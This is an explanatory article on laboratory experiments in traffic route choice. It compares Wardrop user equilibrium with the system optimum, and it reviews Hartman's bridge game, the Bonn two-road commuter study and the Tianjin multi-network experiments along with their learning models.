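# Do people choose routes selfishly? Laboratory tests of Wardrop equilibrium and cooperative routing

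## User equilibrium, system optimum and how an experiment can tell them apart

In a route-choice game, each traveller picks a path through a network, and a path gets worse, usually slower, as more people use its roads. Economists and transport researchers run these games in laboratories with paid participants to learn whether people settle into a pattern where each looks after their own journey or one that is best for the group. The answer matters to transport planners, who have long predicted commuters' routes with models that assume the first pattern (Correa and Stier-Moses, *Wardrop Equilibria*, 2010) and use those predictions to help decide on new roads, bridges and tolls. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) still treats this equilibrium as the key idea in forecasting how trips spread over a network.

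The British traffic researcher J. G. Wardrop described both patterns in 1952. Under his first principle, "the journey times on all the routes actually used are equal", and no unused route would be quicker. Traffic that satisfies this principle is in user equilibrium, which means no driver can shorten their own journey by changing route alone. His second principle is "The average journey time is a minimum" (quoted in Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004, *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*). Traffic that satisfies it is at a system optimum. In *The Braess Paradox*, Nagurney and Nagurney (2020) describe a central controller who assigns routes to produce the system optimum, whereas a user equilibrium needs no controller. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses expect real city traffic to be closer to the user equilibrium.

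### Ten drivers and two roads

Suppose ten people drive from a suburb to a town every morning, and there are two roads. One road always takes 10 minutes. The other takes as many minutes as it has drivers, from 1 minute for a single driver to 10 minutes if all ten use it.

| Drivers on the variable road | Minutes on that road | Total minutes for all ten | Can anyone gain by switching alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
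| 10 | 10 | 100 | No |
| 9 | 9 | 91 | No |
| 8 | 8 | 84 | Yes, a driver on the fixed road saves 1 minute |
| 5 | 5 | 75 | Yes, a driver on the fixed road saves 4 minutes |

When all ten drivers take the variable road, each trip takes 10 minutes. This is a user equilibrium because no driver would save time by switching to the fixed road, which also takes 10 minutes. The system optimum puts five drivers on each road and saves the group 25 minutes in total, but it is unstable because any driver on the fixed road could switch and arrive in 6 minutes instead of 10.

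The row with nine drivers is also an equilibrium, even though the times on the two roads differ and Wardrop's first principle, read literally, fails. The tenth driver, alone on the fixed road, would prefer the others' 9-minute journey, but joining them would make it a 10-minute one, so nobody gains by moving. In game theory, both rows are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A Nash player takes into account how their own move affects the road they join, whereas Wardrop assumes so many drivers that this effect vanishes. The difference between the two roads is therefore a quirk of small numbers. With a thousand drivers, and a variable road that takes one minute per hundred users, it shrinks to a hundredth of a minute.

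Cominetti and colleagues prove in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) that the traffic in every Nash equilibrium approaches a Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players grows and each player's share of the traffic shrinks. The number of players needed depends on the network and, according to *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021), may be very large. Laboratory groups are small, often fewer than twenty people, so the proper benchmark for them is the Nash equilibrium of the game they actually play.

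A Nash equilibrium can be pure, where each player picks a definite route, or mixed, where each picks at random with fixed probabilities. In Hartman's (2009) *A Route Choice Experiment with an Efficient Toll*, eighteen people chose between a highway that always took 20 minutes and a bridge that took 9 minutes plus one for every user. Eleven on the bridge is a pure equilibrium, since both routes then take 20 minutes. (So is ten, by the quirk above, though Hartman sets it aside for simplicity.) But the theory doesn't specify which eleven, and there are 31,824 ways to choose them. Players who cannot talk might randomise instead. If each of the others takes the bridge with probability p, a player who takes it expects a journey of 9 + 1 + 17p minutes. In a mixed equilibrium this equals the highway's 20 minutes, so p = 10/17. The average number on the bridge is then about 10.6, close to the pure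 prediction, but the number varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about 2.1.

### The cost that drivers leave out

The user equilibrium wastes time because a driver who joins a busy road slows everybody already on it and has no reason to take that delay into account. In the ten-driver example, the tenth driver on the variable road travels for 10 minutes and delays each of the other nine by one minute, which adds 19 minutes to the group's total travel time. Taking the fixed road would have added only 10. The sixth driver on the variable road adds 11 minutes (6 of their own and 5 imposed on others) and the fifth adds 9, so the total is lowest with five drivers there. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) expresses the same idea for any network. A little more traffic on a road adds the newcomers' own travel time plus the delay they cause others, but selfish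 drivers respond only to their own travel time.

The gap is how much higher total travel time is at the user equilibrium than at the system optimum. In the example, the totals are 100 and 75, so the gap is one third. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that this is the largest possible gap in any network where travel times are linear, meaning a constant plus an amount proportional to traffic. The equilibrium total in such networks is never more than 4/3 of the optimum.

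Correa and Stier-Moses give a short proof that fixes the travel time on every road at its equilibrium value. Drivers in equilibrium already use the quickest routes at those times, so no other pattern, including the optimum, has a lower total at the fixed times. If a road's time rises by *a* minutes per user, and it has *f* users at equilibrium but only *x* at the optimum, the fixed time is too high by *a*(*f* − *x*) for each of the *x* users, an overstatement of *ax*(*f* − *x*) in all. This is largest when *x* is half of *f*, and even then it is at most a quarter of the road's equilibrium total. The equilibrium total is therefore at most the optimal total plus a quarter of itself, so it is at most 4/3 of the optimal total. In the ten-driver example, each bound holds with equality: the optimum's total is 100 at the fixed times, the overstatement is 25 and the actual optimal total is 75.

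The bound has two limits that matter when interpreting experiments. First, it assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. With a finite number of equal players, the worst-case ratio rises to 2.5 for travel times that increase linearly with traffic. Second, the bound fails when travel times increase more steeply. Roughgarden and Tardos show that the ratio can be arbitrarily large if travel time grows as a high enough power of traffic.

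The gap can also be zero. If each road in the example took as many minutes as it had users, a five-five split would be both the user equilibrium and the system optimum. Roughgarden and Tardos note that the two coincide in any network where each road's travel time is proportional to its traffic. An experiment on such a network could show that people spread themselves evenly, but not why, because selfish and public-spirited drivers would choose the same split. Experimenters choose the cost functions, which determine the size of the gap and therefore how much the results can reveal about motive.

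### Why playing every day changes the prediction

Commuters face the same route choice each morning, and most laboratory games also repeat the choice. In each round, which stands for one day, all players choose at the same time. Repetition lets players reward and punish each other, which can make the system optimum attractive even to people who care only about themselves.

Suppose the ten drivers split evenly between the two roads and swap every day, so that each averages 7.5 minutes instead of 10. If anyone takes the variable road out of turn, all ten return to it permanently. A driver due on the fixed road can save 4 minutes today by cheating, but tomorrow's 5-minute journey will then take 10 minutes, and the same loss will recur every second day after that. If the chance of another day following is always at least about 55 per cent, drivers do not gain by cheating. This is an example of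 the folk theorem in game theory, which says that when play continues indefinitely and players give enough weight to the future, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on them. Berliant (2023) applies the theorem to traffic in *Daily Commuting* and concludes that efficient patterns are among the equilibria of the repeated commute.

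The arrangement can collapse if everyone knows which day is the last. If the fixed road takes ten and a half minutes instead, the variable road is always quicker, even with all ten on it, so a single round has only one equilibrium. On the last day there is no future cooperation to protect, so everyone takes the variable road. Everyone knows this the day before, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier day back to the first. Reinhard Selten, whose commuter experiment in Bonn comes next, made the argument famous in 1978 with the example of a chain store that faces a series of rivals. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains it market by market.

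The unravelling happens only if players have no credible way to reward or punish one another in the final rounds. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions a long enough game with a known end can support nearly every outcome that an endless game can. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, identified exactly when this is possible. If each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of the single round, repeating the game adds no other equilibrium payoffs. If some players have more than one equilibrium payoff, the group can use the difference to reward or punish them near the end. This sometimes lets the group influence the other players too.

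In the original ten-driver example, where the fixed road takes exactly 10 minutes, selfish drivers can cooperate even when the number of rounds is fixed, because a driver's equilibrium journey can take either 9 or 10 minutes. The drivers can take turns until six days remain, then play the equilibrium with nine on the variable road and one on the fixed road, with a different person on the fixed road each day. Each driver then gets at least five 9-minute journeys. If anyone cheats before the last six days, all ten use the variable road until the end, and those journeys take 10 minutes. Cheating therefore saves a driver 4 minutes once but adds at least 5 minutes later. Hartman's bridge game has the same property, with equilibrium journeys of 19 or 20 minutes. Hartman reasonably ignores this small-number effect when predicting traffic, but it is what lets selfish players cooperate in these games.

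The possible outcomes also depend on what players can see. Berliant points out that if drivers cannot observe anyone's past choices, and each is too small to affect traffic noticeably, repeating the game adds no equilibria beyond those of a single day. In a small group, one person's deviation noticeably changes travel times. Scarsini and Tomala, in *Repeated congestion games with bounded rationality*, prove that selfish players can sustain efficient outcomes under public monitoring, where everyone learns the travel time on every road, and under private monitoring, where players learn only the travel times on the roads they used.

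Reaching the system optimum therefore doesn't prove that a group is unselfish. Its members may be altruists, or they may be egoists who understand that they will meet again tomorrow. The theorems show that cooperation is possible in such games, but the one-day equilibrium remains possible too. Only observation can show which of the many equilibria real people reach.

### What happens in a session

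Hartman's experiment followed a fairly typical procedure. Eighteen people sat at computers and learned both travel-time rules. In each round they chose the bridge or the highway without knowing what the others were choosing, and the computer then reported how many had taken the bridge. Participants started with 8,500 points and lost 10 for each minute of travel. At the end, Hartman paid them a dollar for every 50 points left, plus a $5 show-up fee. They earned about $12 to $15 for an hour. The first 20 rounds had no toll, and all the figures below come from those rounds.

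Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, also used two roads and 18 people per session, but they ran 200 rounds and varied the feedback. Participants in some groups learned only their own travel time, while those in others learned the times on both roads.

Converting minutes into money, for example by deducting 20 cents for each minute of travel, gives participants a reason to prefer the quicker road, whatever they think of traffic. It also removes the influence of scenery, habit and preferred arrival times, which helps researchers test the theory but makes it harder to predict behaviour on real roads.

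Eighteen people choosing 20 times make 360 choices, but the choices are not independent. If many of them choose the bridge in round three, all 18 may react in round four, and their reactions shape round five. Each group of people who play together therefore counts as one observation, so Hartman's ten sessions yield ten. Researchers still disagree about how to handle such dependence in experiments generally. Kim (2022) objects to routinely grouping data by session and favours grouping by individual or decision group. In most route-choice games the decision group is the whole session, so the disagreement makes little difference here. A study with only two or three groups is therefore weak evidence, even if it records thousands of choices.

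### Reading the results

The gap between equilibrium and optimum can be calculated before any data are collected. In Hartman's bridge game, the 18 travellers need a total of 360 minutes at equilibrium, with eleven people on the bridge, and 330 at the optimum, with five or six. The gap is 9 per cent, far below the one third in the ten-driver example. Perfect cooperation would have been worth about 33 cents per person per round, a modest incentive to work out a scheme with 17 strangers. However, the two predictions for the number of people on the bridge are far enough apart to test.

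The next measure is the average number of people on each route. Hartman's groups averaged 10.88 people on the bridge, with session averages ranging from 9.90 to 11.35. These results rule out the system optimum. They also rule out choosing by coin toss, which would put an average of nine people on the bridge, because all ten sessions averaged more than that. This check is worth making whenever an equilibrium lies near an even split. However, the average can't be used to distinguish a pure equilibrium (11) from a mixed one (10.6), because the two values are too close together.

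Whether traffic settles helps distinguish a pure equilibrium from a mixed one. Traffic should stop changing once it reaches a pure equilibrium, whereas under a mixed equilibrium the number of people on each route should keep fluctuating from round to round. Hartman's groups often reached the pure equilibrium of eleven people on the bridge and then left it again. The number on the bridge had a standard deviation of 2.21, close to the 2.1 expected if everyone chose at random with the mixed equilibrium's probabilities. Selten and colleagues also report fluctuations that lasted to the end of their sessions. But Hartman's participants were not randomising as the theory describes, because they changed route about 114 times per group and the mixed equilibrium implies 166. An experiment therefore has to track individuals as well as totals, since the totals can look random even when people switch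 routes less often than the theory implies.

The last check is earnings, which are easy to misread. Travel times that beat the equilibrium level suggest cooperation only if they beat every equilibrium. Hartman's travellers would have averaged 19.4 minutes in the equilibrium with ten people on the bridge, compared with 20 in the one with eleven, without cooperating at all. Results worse than equilibrium need not mean that people failed to act in their own interest. An overcrowded bridge slows more people than an underused one helps, so fluctuation raises the average travel time even when the average number of bridge users matches equilibrium. In this game, the group's total time rises by one minute for each unit of variance in that number. Hartman's participants averaged 20.20 minutes, slightly longer than if there had been no bridge, and fluctuation accounts for all of the excess over equilibrium.

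## The Bonn experiment: eighteen commuters, two roads, two hundred rounds

Early laboratory work left open whether daily route choices ever settle down. Iida, Akiyama and Uchida (1992), in *Experimental analysis of dynamic route choice behavior*, repeatedly asked people to choose between two hypothetical parallel routes and found that traffic had trouble converging to equilibrium. A companion paper by Iida, Uno and Uchida, *Experimental Analysis Approach to Estimation of Dynamic Route Choice Model*, describes one such experiment, in which 56 people chose 21 times between a 20-kilometre road and a 15-kilometre road with less capacity. Traffic stayed close to equilibrium from round 9 to round 14, then swung back and forth until the experiment ended. With a single group and so few rounds, nobody could tell whether the swings would have died out. Selten and colleagues therefore ran their Bonn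 experiment for 200 rounds with twelve separate groups of 18 people.

### The two roads

Participants, mostly law and economics students, travelled from A to B by a main road or a side road. The main road took 6 units of time plus 2 for each user, and the side road took 12 plus 3 for each user. The participants never saw these formulas. *Experiments and Simulations on Day-to-Day Route Choice-Behaviour* (Selten, Schreckenberg and colleagues, 2003) reprints their instruction leaflet, which gave the number of rounds. The leaflet's only information about travel times was that traffic slows both roads and that the main road is quicker when both carry the same number of people.

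In each round, participants earned 40 laboratory currency units minus their travel time, with each unit worth 1.5 pfennigs. Everyone also received 200 starting units and 10 marks for turning up. Participants in six groups received feedback only on the road they had taken (private feedback), while those in the other six received feedback on both roads (public feedback).

If *s* people use the side road, a trip takes 12 + 3*s* on that road and 42 − 2*s* on the main road. The two times are equal at *s* = 6, where every trip takes 30 and everyone earns 10. A person who switched from the side road to the main road would then take 32, and one who switched the other way would take 33. Either switch makes the trip longer, so twelve people on the main road and six on the side road is a strict equilibrium. It is also the only equilibrium, unlike in the ten-driver example and Hartman's bridge game,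 where the small number of drivers produced a second one.

The *s* people on the side road earn 28 − 3*s* each, and the 18 − *s* on the main road earn 2*s* − 2 each. The group earns −5*s*² + 66*s* − 36 in total.

| People on the side road | Time on main road | Time on side road | Group payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34 | 24 | 148 |
| 5 | 32 | 27 | 169 |
| 6 (user equilibrium) | 30 | 30 | 180 |
| 7 (system optimum) | 28 | 33 | 181 |
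| 8 | 26 | 36 | 172 |
| 9 | 24 | 39 | 153 |

Total travel time is 540 units at the equilibrium and 539 at the optimum, a difference of about 0.2 per cent. If a group had taken turns perfectly for all 200 rounds, each member would have earned about 17 pfennigs more than the roughly 43 marks earned at equilibrium.

### Steady averages, restless traffic

The average number of people on the side road was 5.98 with private feedback and 6.06 with public feedback. The median was 6 in all twelve groups, and every group's average was within 0.17 of 6. If the participants had chosen by tossing coins, an average of nine would have taken the side road, so they learned something about the roads.

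The number of people on the side road kept changing from round to round, however, with a standard deviation between 1.53 and 1.94, depending on the group. *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I* (Qi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reported the same pattern in a later experiment in Tianjin, which used the same two roads and groups of 16. An average of 5.39 people took the side road, against an equilibrium of 5.2, with a standard deviation of 1.95.

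Selten and colleagues argue that 200 rounds should be enough to reveal any tendency to converge. But the number of people changing roads declined over time in all six groups with public feedback, which casts some doubt on this. (With private feedback it rose in two groups, fell in two and showed no trend in two.) In *Volatile Decision Dynamics* (2002), Helbing, Schönhof and Kern reduced the game to nine players and ran it for much longer, changing the feedback every 500 rounds. Spells in which nobody changed roads gradually grew longer, but this became visible only after about 800 rounds. They expect larger groups to need longer still. The Bonn groups may therefore have been settling too slowly for 200 rounds to show it.

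Public feedback slightly reduced both traffic fluctuations and road changes. The average standard deviation was 1.67, compared with 1.78 under private feedback, and an average of 4.27 people changed road per round instead of 4.82. The difference in fluctuation is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. For road changes, the medians differ at that level, but the means only at about 9 per cent. A plausible reason is that people with private feedback had to use the other road to find out what conditions were like there. The effect was far from uniform, though, since the most volatile of all twelve groups had public feedback.

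### Were people choosing at random?

A mixed equilibrium would produce lasting fluctuation, so Selten and colleagues tested for one. If each of the other 17 players takes the main road with probability *x*, a player can expect to earn 32 − 34*x* on the main road and 51*x* − 26 on the side road. The two are equal at *x* = 58/85, or about 68 per cent. If everyone randomises at this rate, the side road has 5.72 users on average, with a standard deviation of 1.98.

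The predicted average is off by only a third of a person, which is hardly enough to justify Selten and colleagues' word "grossly". But the errors are consistent, with all twelve groups averaging more than the predicted 5.72 people on the side road and having a standard deviation below the predicted 1.98.

The evidence from road changes is much clearer, and shows that people stuck to their roads far more than they would have if they had chosen independently at random each round. Someone who picks a road without regard to the last one changes road with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), or 43 per cent. A group of 18 such people would make 7.8 changes a round, 72 per cent more than the real groups' average of about 4.5.

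This rejects only the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which everyone takes the main road with the same probability, and the game has other equilibria. In one, seven people always take the main road, one always takes the side road, and the remaining ten take the main road 51 per cent of the time. Nobody could gain by choosing differently. This equilibrium implies an average of 5.9 people on the side road, a standard deviation of 1.6 and five road changes a round, all within the range of the Bonn groups. Group totals alone therefore can't rule it out, but the individual records can, because eight people in each group would never change road, whereas only four of the 216 participants never did.

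Later work offers another candidate, stochastic user equilibrium, in which people misjudge travel times by random amounts and choose the road that looks quicker to them. Dixit and Denant-Boèmont, in *Is Equilibrium in Transport Pure Nash, Mixed or Stochastic?* (2014), compared it with pure and mixed equilibria on data from three experiments, and only the stochastic version accurately predicted both the averages and the variances. The stochastic version has an advantage in this comparison because researchers estimate the size of the errors from the choices themselves, whereas they calculate the Bonn mixed equilibrium from the travel times alone.

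### Who changes road, and when

In every Bonn group, the people who changed road most often tended to earn least. The link was stronger with public feedback. With private feedback, some frequent changers earned more than average, perhaps because changing road gave them information. Selten and colleagues conclude that people who change road to get a better payoff do not, on average, get one.

Causation could also run the other way, since someone who has had a string of bad rounds has more reason to move. In a more telling round-by-round comparison, Helbing and colleagues found that players who had just changed road earned significantly less than those who had stayed. They attribute this to overreaction. If the side road has two users too many, two people should leave it, but usually more than two do, and they crowd the other road.

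People differed in what made them switch roads. Direct responders switch after a bad result because they assume the road will be just as crowded next time. Contrary responders switch after a good result because they expect that others noticed it too and will probably crowd onto the same road.

To measure these tendencies, Selten and colleagues sorted each person's rounds by payoff. A payoff below the equilibrium value of 10 counts as bad and one above it as good, while rounds that paid exactly 10 drop out. Let *a* be the number of times a person changed road after a bad payoff and *b* the number of times they stayed. Let *c* and *d* be the corresponding numbers after a good payoff. The Yule coefficient is

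Q = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*).

Q runs from −1 for purely contrary behaviour to +1 for purely direct behaviour, and is near 0 for someone whose moves are unrelated to results. For example, if a person has 80 bad rounds and 80 good ones, and moves after 30 of the bad and 10 of the good, Q is (30 × 70 − 50 × 10) / (30 × 70 + 50 × 10), or 0.62.

The average score was 0.28 under both kinds of feedback, but individual scores varied widely. With cut-offs at +0.5 and −0.5, 44 per cent of participants were direct responders, 14 per cent were contrary responders and 42 per cent were neither. If nobody had responded to results, the scores would have clustered around 0, but more than half were beyond the cut-offs.

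The coefficient gives a perfect +1 to a person who changes road only twice, both times after a bad round. This weakness probably matters little here, because the average participant changed road about 50 times, and how extreme someone's score was did not correlate with how often they changed.

Contrary responders may do better, so long as there are few of them. *Contrarians do better* (Meneguzzer, 2019), which reports a similar two-road experiment, also found more direct than contrary responses, and the contrary responders had shorter journeys on average. If everybody responded contrarily, they would all stay on the crowded road. In the mathematical model from *Modeling the Combined Effect of Travelers' Contrarian Behavior, Learning and Inertia* (Meneguzzer, 2023), a balanced mixture of the two types can steady the traffic because their moves partly cancel out, but too many travellers of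 either type can make it unstable.

Both kinds of responder are looking for a quicker road, but they differ in what they expect others to do. The classification does not measure whether they care about other people's journeys.

### Nine people and two identical roads

Chmura and Pitz (2006), in *Successful strategies in repeated minority games*, studied the problem in its simplest form, with groups of nine people choosing between two identical roads for 100 rounds. In each round, those on the less-used road earned one point each and the rest earned nothing. In six groups, players learned only whether they had won. In another six, they also learned how many people had used each road.

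The group can earn at most four points a round, or 44.4 per person over the session. Participants who knew only their own result averaged 37.4, barely better than the 36.3 expected from coin tosses. Participants given the numbers for both roads averaged 40.8, and the standard deviation of traffic fell from 1.38 to 1.01. One group came within about a point of the maximum.

Feedback made more difference here than in the 18-player game, probably because drivers can learn something about how crowded a road was from their own travel time alone, but very little from knowing only whether they won or lost.

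As in the larger game, people who switched roads less often tended to earn more, and the correlation between switching and earnings was negative in eleven of the twelve groups. The game has a pure equilibrium, although Chmura and Pitz attribute the lasting fluctuation to the lack of one. When the group splits five to four, a loser who moves turns the other road into the majority and still loses. The game does lack a penalty for moving. Even in the best round, five people lose, and none of them would do worse by trying the other road next time. In the 18-player game, a single player who left the equilibrium would earn at least 2 units less.

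### A learning model that looks only at one's own payoffs

Participants got very close to the equilibrium without ever seeing the travel-time formulas they would have needed to calculate it. To explain how, Selten and colleagues tried to reproduce their behaviour with a payoff-sum model, in which simulated players become more likely to repeat choices that have earned high payoffs.

Each player has four strategies: take the main road, take the side road, respond directly or respond contrarily. Each strategy has a number called its propensity, and the player picks it with a probability equal to its share of the total propensity. In the best-fitting version, the propensities start at 4, 3, 3 and 2. The first round has no earlier results to respond to, so only the two road strategies are available and each player takes the main road with probability 4/7.

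Players who start with identical propensities can differ after one round. Suppose ten players take the main road and earn 14 units each, while eight take the side road and earn 4 each. Each player's payoff is added to the propensity of the strategy that earned it. A player who took the main road now has a propensity of 18 for that strategy, out of a total of 26, and so a 69 per cent chance of picking it again. A player who took the side road has a propensity of 7 for the side-road strategy, out of a total of 16, and so a 44 per cent chance of picking it again.

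When a strategy yields a negative payoff, as happens on the side road with ten or more users, the model leaves that strategy's propensity unchanged and adds the size of the loss to the propensity of each of the other three. A player using the direct strategy changes road if their latest payoff was below the median of their payoffs so far and stays if it was above. The contrary strategy does the opposite, and none of these rules uses the equilibrium payoff of 10.

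Early luck matters a great deal in this model. After 100 rounds a player's propensities add up to roughly 900, so one more payoff of 10 shifts the probabilities by about a percentage point at most. Many simulated players therefore drift towards a single strategy and keep to it.

Selten and colleagues simulated 12,100 combinations of starting propensities 1,000 times each. They looked for combinations whose average on each of six measures fell between the lowest and highest values among the twelve real groups, and only 4, 3, 3, 2 met that test.

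| Measure | Lowest real group | Simulation | Highest real group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number on the side road | 5.85 | 5.88 | 6.17 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 1.53 | 1.65 | 1.94 |
| Road changes per round | 3.67 | 5.17 | 5.28 |
| Round of a player's last change, average | 154.78 | 183.73 | 190.39 |
| Yule coefficient, average | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Yule coefficient, standard deviation | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

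This test is lenient because the same data were used to choose the starting values and to judge the result. Three of the six simulated values are also close to the edge of the permitted range. The simulated players change road about 14 per cent more often than real people did, and their average Yule coefficient is half the real one. The model also cannot explain the effect of public feedback, since its players ignore the road they did not take.

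In *An Extended Reinforcement Algorithm for Estimation of Human Behaviour*, Chmura and Pitz (2007) tested the model on larger groups. They ran the two-road game once each with 36, 54, 72 and 90 people, adjusting the payoffs so that the equilibrium still put a third of the players on the side road. For the simulations, they scaled the four starting values in proportion to the number of players. The simulated average number of players on the side road was within about one of the real average each time, but the simulated fluctuation was 6 to 17 per cent too small. The model also needed the response strategies, because no version with only the two roads to choose from could match either the 18-player game or the minority game.

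The simulated players respond only to their own payoffs and have no information about the equilibrium, yet their average traffic is close to it. Simple self-interested learning is therefore enough to explain the main Bonn result, although the good fit doesn't prove that people learned this way.

### What the fluctuation cost

As in Hartman's bridge game, fluctuation lowers the group payoff even when the average is right. This payoff is −5*s*² + 66*s* − 36, and the average of *s*² is the square of the mean plus the variance. With a mean of 6, the average group payoff is therefore 180 − 5 × variance. The variance was about 3.2 with private feedback and 2.8 with public feedback, so the group lost about 16 and 14 units a round to fluctuation.

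Selten, Schreckenberg and colleagues report average payoffs of 9.11 per person per round with private feedback and 9.24 with public feedback, exactly what the formula gives once the small departures of the averages from 6 are included. Failure to settle thus reduced the groups' earnings by around 15 units a round, while a perfectly settled selfish equilibrium would have lowered them by one. The effect on travel time looks milder, since the average trip took about 30.8 units instead of 30, less than 3 per cent longer.

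The ratio of fifteen to one partly reflects the size of the group. In the 90-player version, the equilibrium has 30 people on the side road and the optimum has 33. Being at the equilibrium instead of the optimum adds 45 units to the group's total travel time each round. The standard deviation in that session was 5.02, so fluctuation added about 126 units, less than three times as much. Fluctuation's share of total travel time fell to about 1 per cent.

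It is harder to tell whether the Bonn participants were selfish. Their averages lay at the user equilibrium of 6, well short of the optimum of 7. But a participant who wanted to help the group had no way of knowing that 7 was better than 6, and finding out would have gained the group almost nothing. Once the roads were balanced, the useful way to help everyone was to stop switching roads, which was also in each participant's own interest.

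Helbing and colleagues saw participants switch roads just as often in games where the user equilibrium and the system optimum coincide, and even where the two roads were identical. The fluctuation therefore doesn't indicate a conflict between the two motives either.

The 90-player session separates the two predictions better. An average of 30.02 people took the side road, almost exactly the equilibrium number. But this was a single session, and perfect cooperation would have raised payoffs by only 1 per cent.

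The Kyoto experiment gives more direct evidence of what people were trying to do, because the participants wrote down a predicted travel time for each road before each choice. In 18 or more of the 21 rounds, about 93 per cent of them chose a road they expected to be at least as quick for themselves as the other. However, the instructions had told them that it was rational to choose by predicted travel time.

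## The Tianjin experiments: which rule of adjustment predicts daily choices

The Bonn experiment used only one pair of roads, so its steady averages and fluctuating traffic might have been specific to those roads. Qi and colleagues tested eight networks at Tianjin University, with 312 undergraduates in 17 groups. They wanted a rule for predicting, from one day's travel times, how many people would change route the next day.

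### Eight networks

Twelve groups of 16 played seven of the networks, in 27 sessions between January 2015 and April 2016. Five groups of 24 played the eighth in October 2019. Participants knew that traffic slows every route but never saw the travel-time formulas. After each round they learned the travel time on every route, and they could look back at all earlier times. The computer ended sessions at a random point between 75 and 110 rounds, except for one that stopped at 50. Participants earned a fixed number of points minus their travel time, and took home an average of 98 yuan (about $14).

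In the table, *f* is the number of people on a route, and scenario 5 uses the two Bonn roads.

| Scenario | Travel time on each route | User equilibrium | Average number of users | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + 2*f*; 6 + 2*f* | 8, 8 | 8.04, 7.96 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 10 + 4*f*; 24 + 6*f* | 11, 5 | 10.90, 5.10 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 5 + 2*f*; 12 + 3*f* | 11, 5 | 10.92, 5.08 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 12 + 4*f*; 24 + 6*f* | 10.8, 5.2 | 10.59, 5.41 | 1.88 |
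| 5 | 6 + 2*f*; 12 + 3*f* | 10.8, 5.2 | 10.61, 5.39 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 22 + 4*f*; 24 + 6*f*; 30 + 8*f* | 8, 5, 3 | 7.96, 5.08, 2.96 | 1.50, 1.43, 1.29 |
| 7 | 11 + 2*f*; 12 + 3*f*; 15 + 4*f* | 8, 5, 3 | 7.98, 4.82, 3.20 | 1.67, 1.55, 1.48 |
| 8 | rises with the square of *f* | 12, 8, 4 | 12.1, 7.87, 4.13 | 2.26, 2.19, 1.75 |

Every average is within about 0.2 of a person of the equilibrium shown. In scenarios 4 and 5, the equilibrium shown is the Wardrop equilibrium, which allows fractions of a driver. The Nash equilibrium, which counts only whole people, splits the 16 drivers into 11 and 5, and the averages in those two scenarios differ from it by about 0.4 of a person.

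People's motives are almost impossible to infer from the averages. In scenarios 1, 6, 7 and 8, the user equilibrium is also the system optimum. In the other four, the optimum has one more person on the second road than the equilibrium does, and it reduces the group's travel time by less than 1 per cent. Traffic in those four was shifted slightly towards the optimum, but random mistakes would have the same effect because they make the split between the roads more even.

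In every scenario, the number of participants on each route kept oscillating around its average. Scenarios 2, 4 and 6 repeat scenarios 3, 5 and 7 with all travel times doubled, which also doubles what a participant loses by picking the wrong route. Fluctuation was 4 to 13 per cent smaller in the doubled versions. Higher stakes may slightly reduce fluctuation, though the experiment was not designed to test this.

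In Scenario 8, the average number of users on the smallest route was almost exactly the equilibrium number, but the average travel time was 78.3 units instead of the predicted 70. Most of the extra time arose because travel time rises with the square of traffic, so a crowded day adds more time than a quiet day saves.

### Who leaves which road

Qi and colleagues compared the choices with two standard rules. Under perfect rationality, nobody moves to a road that was slower last time, so when both roads took equally long, nobody moves at all. The second rule, called logit, allows for mistakes. A traveller picks road 1 with probability

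e^(−θ*c*₁) / (e^(−θ*c*₁) + e^(−θ*c*₂)),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the latest travel times and θ measures sensitivity to them. At θ = 0 the traveller tosses a coin, and at a very high θ they almost always pick the quicker road. If both roads took equally long, the rule sends half the travellers to each, whichever road they used before.

On the Bonn roads, after a round with equal travel times, about 23 per cent of the students on the main road and about 43 per cent of those on the side road switched roads. Both rates are above zero but below one half, which suggests that people tend to stay on the same road.

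The second pattern concerns unequal times. In scenario 2, when the second road had been 20 units slower than the first, 48 per cent of its users left. When the first road had been 20 units slower than the second, only 27 per cent of its users did. Two travellers facing the same loss therefore behaved differently depending on which road they were on. In scenario 1, where the roads are identical, the difference disappeared. (Simulated travellers run by language models, in *AI-Driven Day-to-Day Route Choice* (2024), reproduced most of the students' switching patterns but not the unequal leaving rates at equilibrium.)

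The statistical tests for these comparisons treat individual choices as independent, which overstates their precision, since scenarios 2 and 3 had only three sessions each. But the difference at equal travel times appeared in all four asymmetric two-road scenarios.

Some difference in leaving rates is unavoidable when the split is uneven. Over a long session, about as many people must move from the main road to the side road as move back, or one road would empty. If the main road has twice as many users, each of them must be about half as likely to leave. On the Bonn roads, the main road had 1.97 times as many users as the side road, and the side road's leaving rate was 1.9 times as high. The unequal rates are therefore partly a consequence of the uneven split and need not reflect how travellers feel about either road. They do expose a fault in the logit rule, which sends half the travellers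 to each road when travel times are equal and so cannot maintain an uneven split at equal times.

### Route-dependent attraction

To repair the rule, Qi and colleagues gave each route a fixed attraction, η, between 0 and 1. Attraction does two jobs. It makes some users of a route stay without thinking, and it makes the route look quicker than it is to those who do think. The probability that someone on road 1 moves to road 2 is

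*p*₁₂ = (1 − η₁) × e^(−θ*C*₂) / (e^(−θ*C*₁) + e^(−θ*C*₂)).

The first factor, 1 − η₁, is the share of road 1's users who reconsider. The second factor is the logit rule, applied to discounted travel times *C*₁ = (1 − η₁)*c*₁ and *C*₂ = (1 − η₂)*c*₂. People who reconsider may pick the same road again. With three routes, the denominator has three terms. In the model, choices depend only on the latest round, and everyone is alike.

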